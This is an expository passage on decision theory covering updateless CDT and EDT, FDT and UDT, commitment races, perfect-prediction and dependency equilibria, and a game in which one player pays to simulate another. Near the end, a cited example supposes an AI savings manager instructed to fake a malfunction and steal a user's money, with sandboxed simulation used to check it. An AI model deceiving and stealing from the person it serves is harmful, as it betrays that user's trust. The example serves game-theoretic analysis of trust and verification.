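CDT and EDT have updateless forms as well. MacDermott and colleagues write the expected utility of a policy in each theory as follows, where "do" again marks an intervention:

- Updateless CDT: E[U | do(policy)]
- Updateless EDT: E[U | policy]
- FDT: E[U | do(policy)], in a model where changing the policy also changes the policies of any copies

None of the three conditions on what the player has observed. They give these answers:

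| Theory | Pays the driver? | Cooperates with an exact copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma? |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | No | No |
| EDT | No | Yes |
| Updateless CDT | Yes | No |
| Updateless EDT | Yes | Yes |
| FDT | Yes | Yes |

Updateless CDT pays the driver because the hitchhiker's policy helps cause the driver's judgement. It still defects against a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, because changing one copy's policy has no physical effect on the other's. FDT treats the two policies as one thing, so it cooperates.

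These theories also need different information. One could get the information for updateless EDT by watching similar people, and for updateless CDT by assigning policies to people at random. FDT requires knowing what would happen if a calculation had a different answer, and MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody knows, even in principle, how to discover this. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only in doubtful cases such as the smoking illness.

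A follower of ordinary CDT might also pay if the driver makes his prediction by simulating her. At the cash machine, she can't tell whether she is the real hitchhiker or the simulated one. Suppose she thinks each equally likely and cares only about what happens to the real one. Paying costs $1,000 if she is real but causes the driver to rescue the real hitchhiker if she is simulated, so she should pay. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* studies how far adjusted beliefs about one's own location can reproduce the best policy. The approach has limits when a tiny change in a player's policy can cause a sudden change in her situation. For one such problem, the paper proves that CDT can't reach the best policy with any beliefs that take copies seriously and give no weight to situations that had no chance of arising.

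### Two copies and a coin

Suppose two exact copies play the standard trust game after a fair coin decides who moves first. Each cares only about its own payoff. Since they share a policy, each can average what that policy would earn in the two roles:

| Shared policy | As first mover | As second mover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, and repay if trusted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust, and betray if trusted | -1 | 2 | 0.5 |
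| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under updateless EDT and FDT, the copies trust and repay. The second mover has seen the coin and the other copy's trust, and knows she could now take 2, but she keeps to the policy that averages 1. Updateless players don't need binding instructions, because they still judge the policy as they would have before the toss.

UDT 1.0 also succeeds here. Trusting has an average payoff of at least 0.5 whatever the copy would do in the other role, and repaying is better than betraying if there is any chance the copy would trust.

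Updateless CDT does badly because each copy treats the other's policy as fixed. Against a copy that trusts and repays, it would average 1.5 by trusting but betraying when trusted. Both copies therefore plan to betray, so neither has any reason to trust, and both get 0.

The best shared policy can include betrayal, because these players want the highest average for themselves and have no commitment to reciprocity as such. If the second mover got T instead of 2 for betraying, trusting as first mover and betraying as second would average (T - 1) / 2, which is more than 1 when T is above 3. At T = 4, each copy would trust while knowing that the other would betray it, for an average of 1.5.

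Without the coin, a copy who had always known she would move second would have no first-mover payoff to include in the average. FDT would still tell her to repay, as long as the first copy can work out her choice by running the procedure they share. He can then predict her choice almost perfectly, and he stays out if she would betray him.

### Why pay when the ride is already certain?

Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, calls FDT's advice in such cases insane. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he imagines someone who can avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. Under FDT she refuses, because a blackmailer who expected her to refuse would probably have left her alone. Schwarz replies that she is already being blackmailed, so she can no longer avoid it. The hitchhiker at the cash machine also can't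 change what has already happened, though in that case the earlier event, the ride, was welcome.

MacAskill turns this into the principle that someone who knows exactly what each available act would bring her should take the one that brings the most. He then describes a case in which ignoring the principle is fatal. A woman must choose between two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and taking the right one costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box only if she expected the woman to choose the right one, and the predictor made only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. Under FDT, the woman should take the box with the bomb.

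On her prior, a policy of taking the left box even if it contains a bomb kills her once in a trillion trillion cases and is otherwise free, while the opposite policy almost always costs $100. The first policy is therefore better unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion. Demski defends this verdict by arguing that the description of the problem implies that other outcomes were possible and gives their probabilities, so he thinks it fair to judge a policy by all of them. A commenter on MacAskill's note added that the answer depends on what the predictor simulated. If the simulated woman saw no bomb, the real woman's reaction to a bomb doesn't affect the prediction, and UDT also tells her to take the right box.

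Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for paying the driver. First, the hitchhiker would have bound herself to pay if she could, so it should be rational to act as if she had. Second, a rational person should never expect new information to harm her, but followers of EDT will pay to avoid it. Third, and most importantly, people who pay end up better off, since most of those who would refuse die in the desert.

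Schwarz replies that this depends on which people we compare. Among hitchhikers who have reached the city, those who refuse to pay are $1,000 richer. It also depends on the environment, since someone might reward followers of CDT and punish followers of FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that unfair because it penalises a way of thinking, whereas the driver cares only about what the hitchhiker will do. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proves that CDT outperforms EDT if people's beliefs are correct and their decision theory affects their payoffs only through their acts. The hitchhiker's case violates the second condition, because the driver has already responded to how she makes decisions by the time she acts. The two sides therefore can't settle the dispute by comparing average payoffs until they agree on whether to count that response.

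Gauthier's 1994 test offers a middle position. The hitchhiker who pays is still far better off than if she had never had the policy, so she should pay. The woman facing the bomb would be worse off, so she may take the other box. Demski and colleagues use another case, counterfactual mugging, to motivate UDT. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the player for $10. If it lands tails, he gives her $100, but only if she would have paid after heads. The policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 - 0.5 × 10 = $45 by her prior, so under UDT she hands over $10 after heads, although she will get nothing for it. Under Gauthier's test she need not pay, much as the woman facing the bomb need not keep to her policy. But a predictor who knew that she used this test would give her nothing after tails, which is the sort of loss that updateless theories aim to avoid.

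### Are the two sides answering different questions?

MacAskill suggests that one can ask what kind of person to be as well as what to do. Like Parfit, he thinks it can be right to be someone who pays the driver and still wrong to pay when the time comes.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) offers a different reconciliation. (LessWrong is the online forum where much of this work appeared.) The paper argues that, since everyone agrees that binding oneself in advance is often useful, people should make one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. The hitchhiker then pays out of loyalty to her past self, even if paying is irrational. The proposal assumes that people can bind themselves just by resolving to, which Kavka's toxin puzzle calls into question.

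Demski argues that the two sides are answering the same question. In *Coherent Care* (2026), he treats a decision problem as a test that can be run on any decision procedure to see how well it does on average. People who would pay the driver do better on this test, so he counts paying as the better answer. He adds that a person's decisions serve shared purposes, so good advice for one shouldn't defeat the others. A causal decision theorist can accept this as a goal and still deny that the hitchhiker's refusal defeats anything, since by then her earlier self has already been rescued.

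Schwarz also thinks that a better way to design successful people is to change what they care about. This would handle most real-life cases, but like altruism or guilt in the trust game, it replaces the payoffs that made the problem hard.

### What counts as the same procedure?

FDT requires a fact about which calculation someone is running, and MacAskill doubts that there is one. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows one. The two machines calculate different things if the sign means the same on both, but the same thing in different notation if it means the opposite on the foreign one. Nothing inside the machines determines which is true, so there may also be nothing about a driver's brain that determines whether he has run the hitchhiker's procedure.

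He also notes that people can predict a choice without modelling the reasoning behind it. If Scots tended to take one box and the English two, for example, a predictor could go by nationality. FDT then seems to recommend taking both boxes, although people who favour one box rarely ask how the predictor works. Demski suggested that FDT's defenders could accept this result. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) likewise bases the case for one box on the assumption that player and predictor both depend on the player's decision procedure. On this view, a second mover in the trust game has a reason to repay a first mover who has studied her, but none to repay one who trusts everybody from her town.

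The predictor doesn't need to think as the player does. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains that the hitchhiker's decision procedure can be an input to the driver's, much as a person's reputation is. This answers the complaint that the driver isn't a copy of her, but it leaves open how good a model of her must be to count. MacAskill thinks any cut-off would be arbitrary, since a tiny change in the predictor could reverse the right choice. Abrupt change alone is not very worrying, because the hitchhiker's best policy also changes abruptly when the driver's accuracy passes 0.5003, where her expected payoffs cross. It is harder to say what should vary smoothly as a crude indicator gradually becomes a model of her.

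Schwarz objects to supposing that a decision procedure has a different output from its actual one. If the procedure in fact outputs "pay" in the hitchhiker's case, it is mathematically impossible for it to output "refuse", and anything follows from an impossibility, including that the driver would have rescued her anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the lack of a good account of such suppositions is their theory's main drawback. They consider the difficulty technical, because mathematicians often reason sensibly about unproved claims that may turn out to be impossible.

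Under FDT, too many things can also count as depending on a decision. Schwarz describes a woman who is sure that having children would make her miserable but believes that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she would probably not exist, and she prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends that she have children. Her father corresponds to the driver, and she, like the passenger who pays after the ride, accepts a loss for a benefit she already has.

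### How old should the prior be?

UDT selects the best policy relative to a prior but doesn't specify which prior to use, a drawback Demski acknowledges in *Coherent Care*. CDT and EDT require only a person's current beliefs, while a follower of UDT must also decide which earlier beliefs to judge policies by, including which mathematical truths those beliefs should contain.

Choosing a policy instead of an act matters most when an agent is unsure what is worth wanting. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski imagines a machine that will soon learn whether people value puppies or rainbows, and initially thinks each equally likely. Making puppies yields 90 units of value if people value puppies, and making rainbows yields 100 if they value rainbows. A policy of learning first and then making what people value averages 95, while making rainbows regardless averages 50, so the machine chooses to learn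 first.

Now suppose that people, whether they value rainbows or puppies, also care about what the machine would have done in the other case. Making rainbows regardless is then worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, an average of 100. Learning still averages 95, because it satisfies people's values in only one of the two cases. An updateless machine would therefore make rainbows even after finding that people love puppies. One reader thought this was correct, given the assumptions. Demski thinks it would be an avoidable disaster. He proposes treating the two hypotheses as bargainers, each guaranteed at least what it would get if the machine updated normally, and choosing the policy that maximises the product of their gains above that level. This fails if the values under the two hypotheses are exactly opposed, since any gain for one is then a loss for the other.

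A prior can also omit possibilities. The hitchhiker may never have considered that a driver might rescue everyone he meets. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes that people revise their prior when they think of a new possibility, and judge their policy by the revised prior. The hitchhiker would still ignore the fact that she has been rescued, but she would consider a kind of driver she had overlooked. However, a selfish person at the cash machine has a strong incentive to think of new possibilities that would justify not paying, and a driver who foresees this will trust her less.

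### When the first mover cannot read the second

If the driver only guesses, a is 0.5 whatever the hitchhiker's policy is. Paying is then worth 499,500 and refusing 500,000, so an updateless hitchhiker refuses. In the standard trust game, an updateless second mover would likewise betray. A first mover who knows that she is selfish and updateless, and that he can't read her, should therefore stay out, exactly as he would against a follower of CDT. (If he can pay to find out what she will do, her policy may also affect whether he bothers.)

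Soares has argued that people read each other's policies all the time, because faces and manners reveal how people make decisions. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, finds his examples unconvincing. Someone's face may reveal the thought of cheating, which she has before she decides anything, rather than how she makes decisions. According to the tickle defence, once she has noticed that thought, her eventual act may give her no further evidence about how others see her. She may still have good reason to become an honest person, but that reason is causal, and CDT already recognises it.

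DiGiovanni also doubts that followers of FDT or UDT would outcompete followers of CDT, because CDT's followers can commit themselves whenever doing so would influence others. In the comments, one reader replied that people who commit themselves so often have in effect adopted the rival theory. DiGiovanni disagreed, because they would still take the extra payoff whenever their commitment had influenced nobody. The two groups differ in the case of a hitchhiker who never had a chance to commit, and how much this matters depends on how often people are in her position.

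### Threats and races to commit

Updateless choice makes promises believable and, as Demski and colleagues note, threats too. If the proposer in a $10 ultimatum game can foresee the responder's policy, the responder does well to have a policy of rejecting any offer below $5. She does even better with a policy of rejecting any offer below $9, as long as the proposer gives in. But the proposer may be updateless too. If his policy is to offer $1 whatever the responder would do, her threat has no influence on him, and both get nothing.

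So each player wants the other to adapt. In the game of Chicken, a driver who swerves alone gets -1 and the other gets 1, each gets 0 if both swerve, and each gets -10 if they crash. If a driver thinks the other will swerve with probability p, driving straight has an expected payoff of p - 10(1 - p) and swerving has an expected payoff of -(1 - p). Driving straight is better when p is above 0.9. If two drivers are each 95 percent sure that the other will swerve, both expect to gain by committing to drive straight, and they crash as a result.

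Either could avoid this by waiting to see what the other has done, but a driver known to wait will always have to swerve for one who doesn't. *The Commitment Races problem* generalises the point. People who choose by expected consequences may want to commit as early as possible, before they learn anything that would make them give way, and some of these hasty commitments will be disastrous. Even thinking carefully about the other player can be a disadvantage if it reveals that she has already committed.

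Updateless players can still be caught in the race, even though they can act at any time as if they had committed themselves at the start. DiGiovanni accepts that acting this way could prevent some careless commitments. But two updateless drivers who each refuse to let their policy depend on the other's are back in the original game, choosing in ignorance of each other. Their choices depend on their priors, which may not agree.

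Trust games don't avoid this problem entirely. If the first mover can see exactly how likely the second mover is to repay, the second mover would like a policy of repaying only just over half the time, as she would if she could commit to randomising. But an updateless first mover may have a policy of trusting only people who repay at least 90 percent of the time. If she adapted to his policy, she would get 1.1 and he would get 0.8. If neither adapts, he stays out and both get 0. The copies in the coin example agree on a policy because each has the same chance of either role. Players with fixed roles both prefer some trust to none, but they disagree about how to divide the gains.

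A common proposal is to insist on a fair share and punish unfair demands only as much as necessary, as the responder does when she accepts low offers just rarely enough that a greedy proposer gains nothing. This works well against a proposer who adapts to her policy. DiGiovanni asks why she should expect him to adapt when she deliberately doesn't adapt to him. She also can't assume that her choice settles his just because they both follow FDT. They may model the situation differently or start from different evidence, in which case they aren't running the same procedure in the relevant sense.

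Recent work has not resolved this. Demski and colleagues prove that a follower of UDT 1.1 never prefers to rewrite her own decision procedure, provided that her payoffs depend only on how she behaves. The theorem concerns whether she has reason to trust herself, and it relies on her own prior, which may be badly wrong about her opponent. The general commitment proposed in 2026, to do "whatever it would have been good to commit to", has a similar gap, because the phrase has no settled meaning when the answer depends on the commitment of another player who is using the same formula. Defenders of updateless choice reply that a sensible prior can favour studying other people before making demands of them. That is true, but a player has to decide how much to study before she knows what she would learn, and an opponent who expects her to study for a long time has more reason to commit early.

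A more modest approach is to reduce the harm from failure. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes safe Pareto improvements, which are restrictions that players can place on their own commitments with a guarantee that nobody ends up worse off. Two drivers might agree, for example, that whenever both would have driven straight on, each will pay a fine of 5 units instead of crashing and losing 10. They still disagree about who should swerve, and their demands may still clash, but each would then lose half as much. DiGiovanni considers such agreements the closest thing to a general solution, though not a complete one. Each driver has to believe that the other won't become more aggressive now that a clash is less harmful.

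## Equilibria in which earlier players foresee later moves

An updateless second mover repays because she judges her policy by the beliefs she held before the first mover chose. Some game theorists reach the same result by changing what a player assumes about the past. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the second mover treats the first mover's trust as fixed. Fourny and colleagues propose an alternative, the perfect prediction equilibrium, in which she assumes that he foresaw her choice and that, if she had chosen differently, he would have foreseen that too and responded to it.

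### What the players assume

The equilibrium applies to games without chance moves in which players always know what has happened so far and are never indifferent between two endings. The players are rational, and they have common knowledge of how the game will end and of the reasoning that leads there. They also have common knowledge that an earlier player would have moved differently if a different later move had given him reason to.

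In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) keeps the formula of causal decision theory but doesn't hold earlier predictions fixed. Fourny assumes that if the player had chosen differently, the prediction would still have been correct. This doesn't require one player's choice to cause the other's. Under this assumption, taking one box in Newcomb's problem is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000.

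Evidential decision theory (EDT) gives the same figures for a perfect predictor. But a second mover who follows EDT treats the first mover's trust as certain once she has seen it, while Fourny's approach still lets her ask what he would have done if she were going to betray him.

### Ruling out endings

The players work forwards from the first move, ruling out endings that they could not have foreseen and still reached. At each decision point that they know the game will reach, they apply two principles:

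1. They rule out an ending if the player choosing there would have avoided it had he foreseen it. He would have avoided it if another move guaranteed him more, whatever happened afterwards.
2. If every ending still possible after one move is better for him than every ending still possible after his other moves, he makes that move.

They ignore any ending they have already ruled out, and go on to the next decision point.

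In the standard trust game, the first mover gets 0 if he stays out, -1 if he trusts the second mover and she betrays him, and 1 if he trusts her and she repays him. If he had foreseen betrayal, he would have stayed out, and she would have had no chance to betray him. The players therefore rule betrayal out. Repayment is then the only possible outcome of trusting her, so he trusts her and she repays.

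The argument that rules out betrayal is a proof by contradiction. It assumes that everyone foresaw betrayal and works out what would follow. In that case he would stay out, and this step is valid even though he doesn't actually stay out.

Only the order of each player's payoffs matters. If the first mover lost 1,000 units from betrayal instead of 1, he would still trust the second mover, although an ordinary first mover would need to be about 99.9 percent sure of repayment. His trust is reasonable only if he has no doubt about his prediction.

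### The take-or-leave game

In the take-or-leave game, a referee puts dollars on a table one at a time, and two players take turns. Each can take the pot, which ends the game, or leave it to grow. Fourny and colleagues adjust the payoffs so that the player who misses out also does better as the pot grows. Suppose that Peter moves first, the referee has five dollars, and the payoffs are as follows:

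| How the game ends | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter takes $1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mary takes $2 | 0 | 2 |
| Peter takes $3 | 3 | 1 |
| Mary takes $4 | 2 | 4 |
| Peter takes $5 | 5 | 3 |

By backward induction, Peter takes the first dollar, just as Ann stops at once in the centipede game.

Now suppose they reason by perfect prediction. If Mary took $2, Peter would get nothing, which is less than the $1 he can take at once, so they rule that ending out. The later endings give him $3, $2 or $5, so he leaves the pot. Mary leaves it too, because they have ruled out her taking $2. On his next turn, Peter can take $3, but he would get only $2 if he left the pot and Mary took $4, so they rule that ending out as well. Both leave the pot again. Peter then takes $5 instead of $1, and Mary gets $3 instead of nothing.

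If the referee had only four dollars, Peter would take the pot at $3, because the only later ending would give him 2. Mary would get 1 after passing up the chance to take 2. She would have given up a unit she could have had, as a second mover does by repaying.

### What the theorems guarantee

Fourny and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they consider has exactly one perfect prediction equilibrium. At each decision point, nothing can rule out the remaining ending that the player likes best, so at least one ending survives. If endings survived after two different moves at that point, the player could avoid the worst of them by making the other move, so all the surviving endings must follow the same move.

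The equilibrium is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other ending is better for both players. If there were a better ending, the players must have ruled it out at some point because the player choosing there could guarantee himself more. But the equilibrium would give him even less than that ending, so they would have ruled out the equilibrium too.

Foresight doesn't always benefit both players. Fourny and colleagues compare perfect prediction with subgame perfection across the 18 ways in which two players can rank the endings of a two-move game like the trust game. The two agree in 15 of them. In the trust game, which is one of the three exceptions, both players do better under perfect prediction. In the other two, the second mover does worse.

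Suppose Peter can either leave Mary alone, for payoffs of 1 to him and 2 to her, or demand something from her. If she resists, he gets 0 and she gets 1. If she gives in, he gets 2 and she gets 0. Under subgame perfection, she would resist a demand, so he leaves her alone. Under perfect prediction, the players rule out resistance because Peter would not have made a demand that he expected her to resist. He therefore makes the demand, and she gives in.

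It is hard to accept that Mary should give in. Resisting is better for her once the first player has made the demand, and a policy of resisting would have stopped him from making it, so CDT, EDT and updateless choice all tell her to resist. She gives in only because he could not have foreseen resistance and still made the demand. In the trust game, the second mover could never reach the ending that perfect prediction rules out if she were known to choose it, and being known to choose it would leave her worse off. In the demand game, being known to resist would leave Mary better off.

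The same difficulty affects a moral principle that Fourny takes from the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who first proposed this kind of equilibrium. Dupuy's principle is never to do something that would have been impossible if others had anticipated it. It forbids betraying someone's trust, but also resisting a demand that nobody would have made had they expected resistance.

### Simultaneous and hidden moves

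Fourny extended the idea to games in which players choose at the same time. The players repeatedly rule out any ending that gives someone less than he could guarantee given the endings that remain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, each player can guarantee 0 by defecting. This rules out the two endings in which only one cooperates, since the cooperator gets -1. Cooperating now guarantees 1, which rules out joint defection, so both cooperate.

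The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached this answer in 1983. He argued that identical reasoners in a symmetric game must choose alike, so they need only compare joint cooperation with joint defection. Fourny's procedure doesn't require the players to be in identical positions.

But some simultaneous games have no such equilibrium. Suppose two friends want to go to the same party but prefer different ones. Each gets 4 if they meet at his own favourite, 3 if they meet at the other's, 2 if each goes to his own favourite, and 1 if each goes to the other's. Each can guarantee himself 2 by going to his own favourite, which rules out the outcome worth 1. Going to the other's favourite now guarantees 3, which rules out the outcome worth 2. Only the two meetings remain, and going to his own favourite would now guarantee each friend 4. Each meeting gives one friend only 3, so both are ruled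 out and no outcome is left. If the friends chose in turn, they would meet at the first friend's favourite.

A further extension covers games in which players see only some of the earlier moves. Fourny (2019), in *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime*, proves that such a game has at most one equilibrium, again assuming no ties, and that this equilibrium is Pareto optimal if it exists. Both extensions therefore lose only the guarantee that an equilibrium exists.

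### Dependency equilibria

Perfect prediction leaves no room for error or chance. A more flexible approach describes how the players' choices are correlated. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, starts with a probability for every pair of strategies. These probabilities form a dependency equilibrium if each player uses only strategies that have the highest expected payoff given what they indicate about the other player. For Ann, who might use strategy aᵢ, the condition is

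Σₖ P(bₖ | aᵢ) × u(aᵢ, bₖ) ≥ Σₖ P(bₖ | aⱼ) × u(aⱼ, bₖ)

for every alternative aⱼ. The bₖ are the other player's strategies, and u is Ann's payoff. The same condition applies to the other player.

In a Nash equilibrium, P(bₖ), the probability that the other player chooses bₖ, is the same whatever Ann does. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium allows strategies to be correlated, but a player who considers deviating assumes that the other's behavior would stay the same, so both players still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a dependency equilibrium, the correlation can hold even when a player considers an alternative.

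Suppose that in the trust game, "trust" and "repay if trusted" almost always go together, and that the rare first mover who stays out almost always faces a second mover who would betray him. Trusting is then worth nearly 1 to him and staying out is worth 0. Planning to repay is worth nearly 1 to her and planning to betray is worth nearly 0. As the exceptions become rarer, these probabilities approach certain trust and repayment, which Spohn's definition counts as an equilibrium. (The limit avoids dividing by zero for strategies that nobody uses.)

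Spohn proves that any pair of definite strategies is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. But every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, including the one in which the first player stays out and the second plans to betray. In another dependency equilibrium, the probability is divided equally among repaid trust, betrayed trust, and staying out when the second player would have betrayed. The first player then expects 0 from either strategy, and the second expects 1 from either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for every payoff from 0 to 1, there is a dependency equilibrium in which both players expect that payoff.

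This variety is typical. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) contrasts the isolated Nash equilibria of a typical game with its much larger set of dependency equilibria. It also studies a concept in between, which allows correlations only between players linked in a graph. With only two players, this concept doesn't narrow the choice of equilibrium, because the graph either allows correlation between them or rules it out.

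### How acts can have a common cause

A dependency equilibrium seems to require each player's act to influence the other's, which would be a causal loop. Spohn avoids this by including the players' decisions in the model as well as their acts. Suppose a second mover decides on Monday to repay. On Tuesday the first mover notices that she is disposed to repay and trusts her, and on Wednesday she repays. Her decision caused both his trust and her repayment. If a model leaves the decision out, her repayment on Wednesday appears to influence his trust on Tuesday.

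Spohn concludes that she should evaluate the decision as well as the act, because the decision affects his trust. He had defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem for more than twenty years before changing his mind on these grounds. A follower of CDT can agree that the decision was worth making on Monday. Spohn adds that she needn't decide again on Wednesday, because a rational person decides at whatever time brings the best results and then carries it out. He presents this as a causal version of McClennen's resolute choice.

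If an earlier event, such as a similar upbringing, caused both his trust and her decision, then her decision didn't affect him, and Spohn accepts the usual causal answer. Spohn's argument therefore works best when the first mover has had a chance to observe her. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) uses dependency equilibria for agents who have never interacted, and notes that these agents lack the earlier causal contact on which Spohn's account relies.

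In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Spohn imagines the two players influencing each other while they decide. But he also thinks that players should see their decisions as linked even if they have had no contact, and he compares this link to the one between entangled photons. Entanglement shows that results can be correlated without one causing the other, but it isn't evidence that two strangers' decisions are correlated.

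### When only one player reasons this way

Fourny and colleagues consider only games in which everyone reasons by perfect prediction. If the second mover in a trust game reasons this way and the first mover follows CDT, the first mover will trust her as long as he knows that she will repay. If instead the first mover reasons this way and the second mover follows CDT, she will betray him, and he will get -1 if he wrongly thought that she reasoned as he did.

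Fourny and colleagues point out that predictions needn't be perfect, as long as the players believe they are. Fourny suggests that this could describe honest people who think others can easily read their intentions. Such a belief protects the first mover only if the second mover shares it.

Even a small doubt can undermine the argument. Suppose he is 90 percent sure that she reasons by perfect prediction, and otherwise expects her to betray him. Trusting her has an expected value of 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8, so he trusts her. If she knows this, she knows he would have trusted her even if she were going to betray him. She then loses her reason to repay, and if he realizes this, he loses his reason to trust her.

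Players who follow CDT could still base a binding contract on the perfect prediction equilibrium, as Fourny and colleagues suggest. This would work in the trust game, but in the demand game Mary would refuse to sign.

### After a move that nobody foresaw

Suppose staying out gives the first mover 3 instead of 0, and the other payoffs are unchanged. He should stay out under either kind of equilibrium. If he trusts the second mover anyway, subgame perfection implies she should betray him. Perfect prediction gives no answer, because it doesn't define choices at points the game was not going to reach, or even assume that players would be rational there.

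If the first player unexpectedly trusts the second, she learns that he either is not a rational player who foresees everything or made a slip. Either way, she can no longer assume that he would have stayed out if he had expected betrayal, so she has no reason to give up the extra unit she would gain by betraying him. Fourny and colleagues avoid the backward-induction paradox by ignoring points that are never reached, but a player who is surprised to reach one still has to choose.

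### Does the assumption already contain the result?

Perfect prediction leads Mary to give in to a harmful demand, so it does not simply assume cooperation. But it rules out betrayal in the trust game very quickly, because nobody can betray a rational first mover who always foresees what will happen. A causal decision theorist will reply that a second mover who has seen his trust can still betray him, and that her betrayal would only show that he had failed to foresee it. Fourny would count her betrayal as a sign that she was irrational or that the assumptions did not hold. This is consistent, but it gives her no reason to accept those assumptions.

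Spohn sees this kind of circularity in the argument that people in identical situations will act alike and should therefore cooperate. He objects that they would also act alike if they both defected. His own theory has a similar gap, because joint cooperation and joint defection are both dependency equilibria. He answers that rational players' choices will be correlated in the way that is best for both. In a dialogue at the end of his paper, a sceptic objects that this sounds like choosing one's beliefs for their benefits. Spohn's spokesman denies this, saying that the players believe in their common rationality and that this belief has consequences. But the belief leads them to expect cooperation only if they already think that rational players cooperate.

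The sceptic also asks why a player who finds herself linked to another shouldn't break the link and take the extra payoff. The spokesman calls this "the hardest question of all". He suggests that the players may have a joint commitment that would be irrational to violate, but concedes that violating it seems to harm only the other player. He ends by claiming only that players may see their decisions as linked, and that cooperation is then one rational option. In the trust game, the second mover has even more reason to doubt the link, because she already knows that the first mover has trusted her.

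## Paying to predict the other player

In a perfect prediction equilibrium, the first mover predicts the second mover's choice for free and without error. Suppose instead that he can pay to find out what she will do. He will pay only if he thinks she might betray him, and she will be tempted to betray him only if she thinks he might not pay. Some trust survives even when both follow causal decision theory (CDT), each making a best reply to the other.

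### Alice and the savings manager

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings that earn no interest, and a company named Bobble offers her an AI system to manage them. If the AI cooperates, it makes $50,000 in profit, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and steal all $150,000.

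If Alice trusts Bobble, she gains $25,000 if it cooperates and loses $100,000 if it betrays her, so she would need to be 80 percent sure of cooperation to trust it. Bobble does better by betraying her once she trusts it, so she walks out if she doesn't simulate it.

Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do, and she then trusts it only if it cooperates. This gives her a third option (Alice's payoff comes first):

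| | AI cooperates | AI betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 25, 25 | -100, 150 |
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | -7, 0 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The simulation is always right, and the AI can't react to being simulated. Bobble must set the AI's instructions before Alice decides whether to look. Those instructions cause what she sees, so Bobble can have a reason under CDT to make the AI cooperate, just as CDT can recommend a pill that makes the second mover repay. If the AI instead chose for itself after Alice had trusted it, and wanted only Bobble's profit, an accurate simulation would show it betraying her.

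If Alice always simulated the AI, Bobble would always have it cooperate. Alice could then save the fee by trusting the AI without simulating it, but if she always did that, Bobble would have it betray her. Both players therefore randomise in the equilibrium with trust.

Let d be the probability that Bobble betrays. Blind trust is worth 25(1 - d) - 100d to Alice, and simulating is worth 25(1 - d) - 7. These are equal when 100d = 7, so d is 0.07. Let s be the probability that Alice simulates. Cooperating is worth 25 to Bobble whether or not she simulates, and betraying is worth 150(1 - s), because he gains from it only when she doesn't simulate. These are equal when s is 5/6, so Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly.

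Alice expects to gain 25 × 0.93 - 7 = 16.25, and Bobble expects to gain 25. Alice would also gain 25 if she could trust Bobble completely, so she bears the whole cost of distrust, 8.75. About 5.8 of this is simulation fees, and the rest comes from thefts she fails to prevent and profits she misses when she catches a dishonest AI.

Neither player has a positive reason to randomise in exactly these proportions, because the two options each player uses are equally good. But any other proportions would give one of the players a reason to change. The proportions may be easier to imagine as a market in which 7 percent of managers are dishonest and five in six customers check.

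With the standard payoffs and a simulation cost of c units, the second mover betrays with probability c and the first mover simulates half the time. The first mover's expected payoff is 1 - 2c, or 0.8 at a cost of 0.1, and the second mover's is 1. If simulating costs more than half a unit, this equilibrium disappears because the first mover does better by staying out.

### Why cheaper simulation isn't used more

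One might expect Alice to simulate more often if the price fell. In this equilibrium she doesn't:

| Cost of simulating | Chance that Bobble betrays | Chance that Alice simulates | Alice's gain | Bobble's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 | 6.25 | 25 |

Alice has to simulate Bobble at a rate that makes it indifferent between cooperating for a safe 25 and betraying for a chance at 150. Bobble doesn't pay the simulation fee, so this rate doesn't depend on the fee. The fee does affect Alice, so Bobble's rate of betrayal has to change with it to keep her indifferent. A lower fee therefore makes Bobble betray less often but doesn't make Alice simulate more often. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that as the fee changes, the simulator's strategy stays constant and the other player's changes linearly, except at a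 finite number of fees where the equilibrium can change abruptly.

In Alice's game, one such point is a simulation cost of 20. Above that, she would lose money on average, so she walks out. Bobble therefore has good reason to share enough code to bring the cost below 20, but gains nothing by lowering it further.

### The equilibrium without trust

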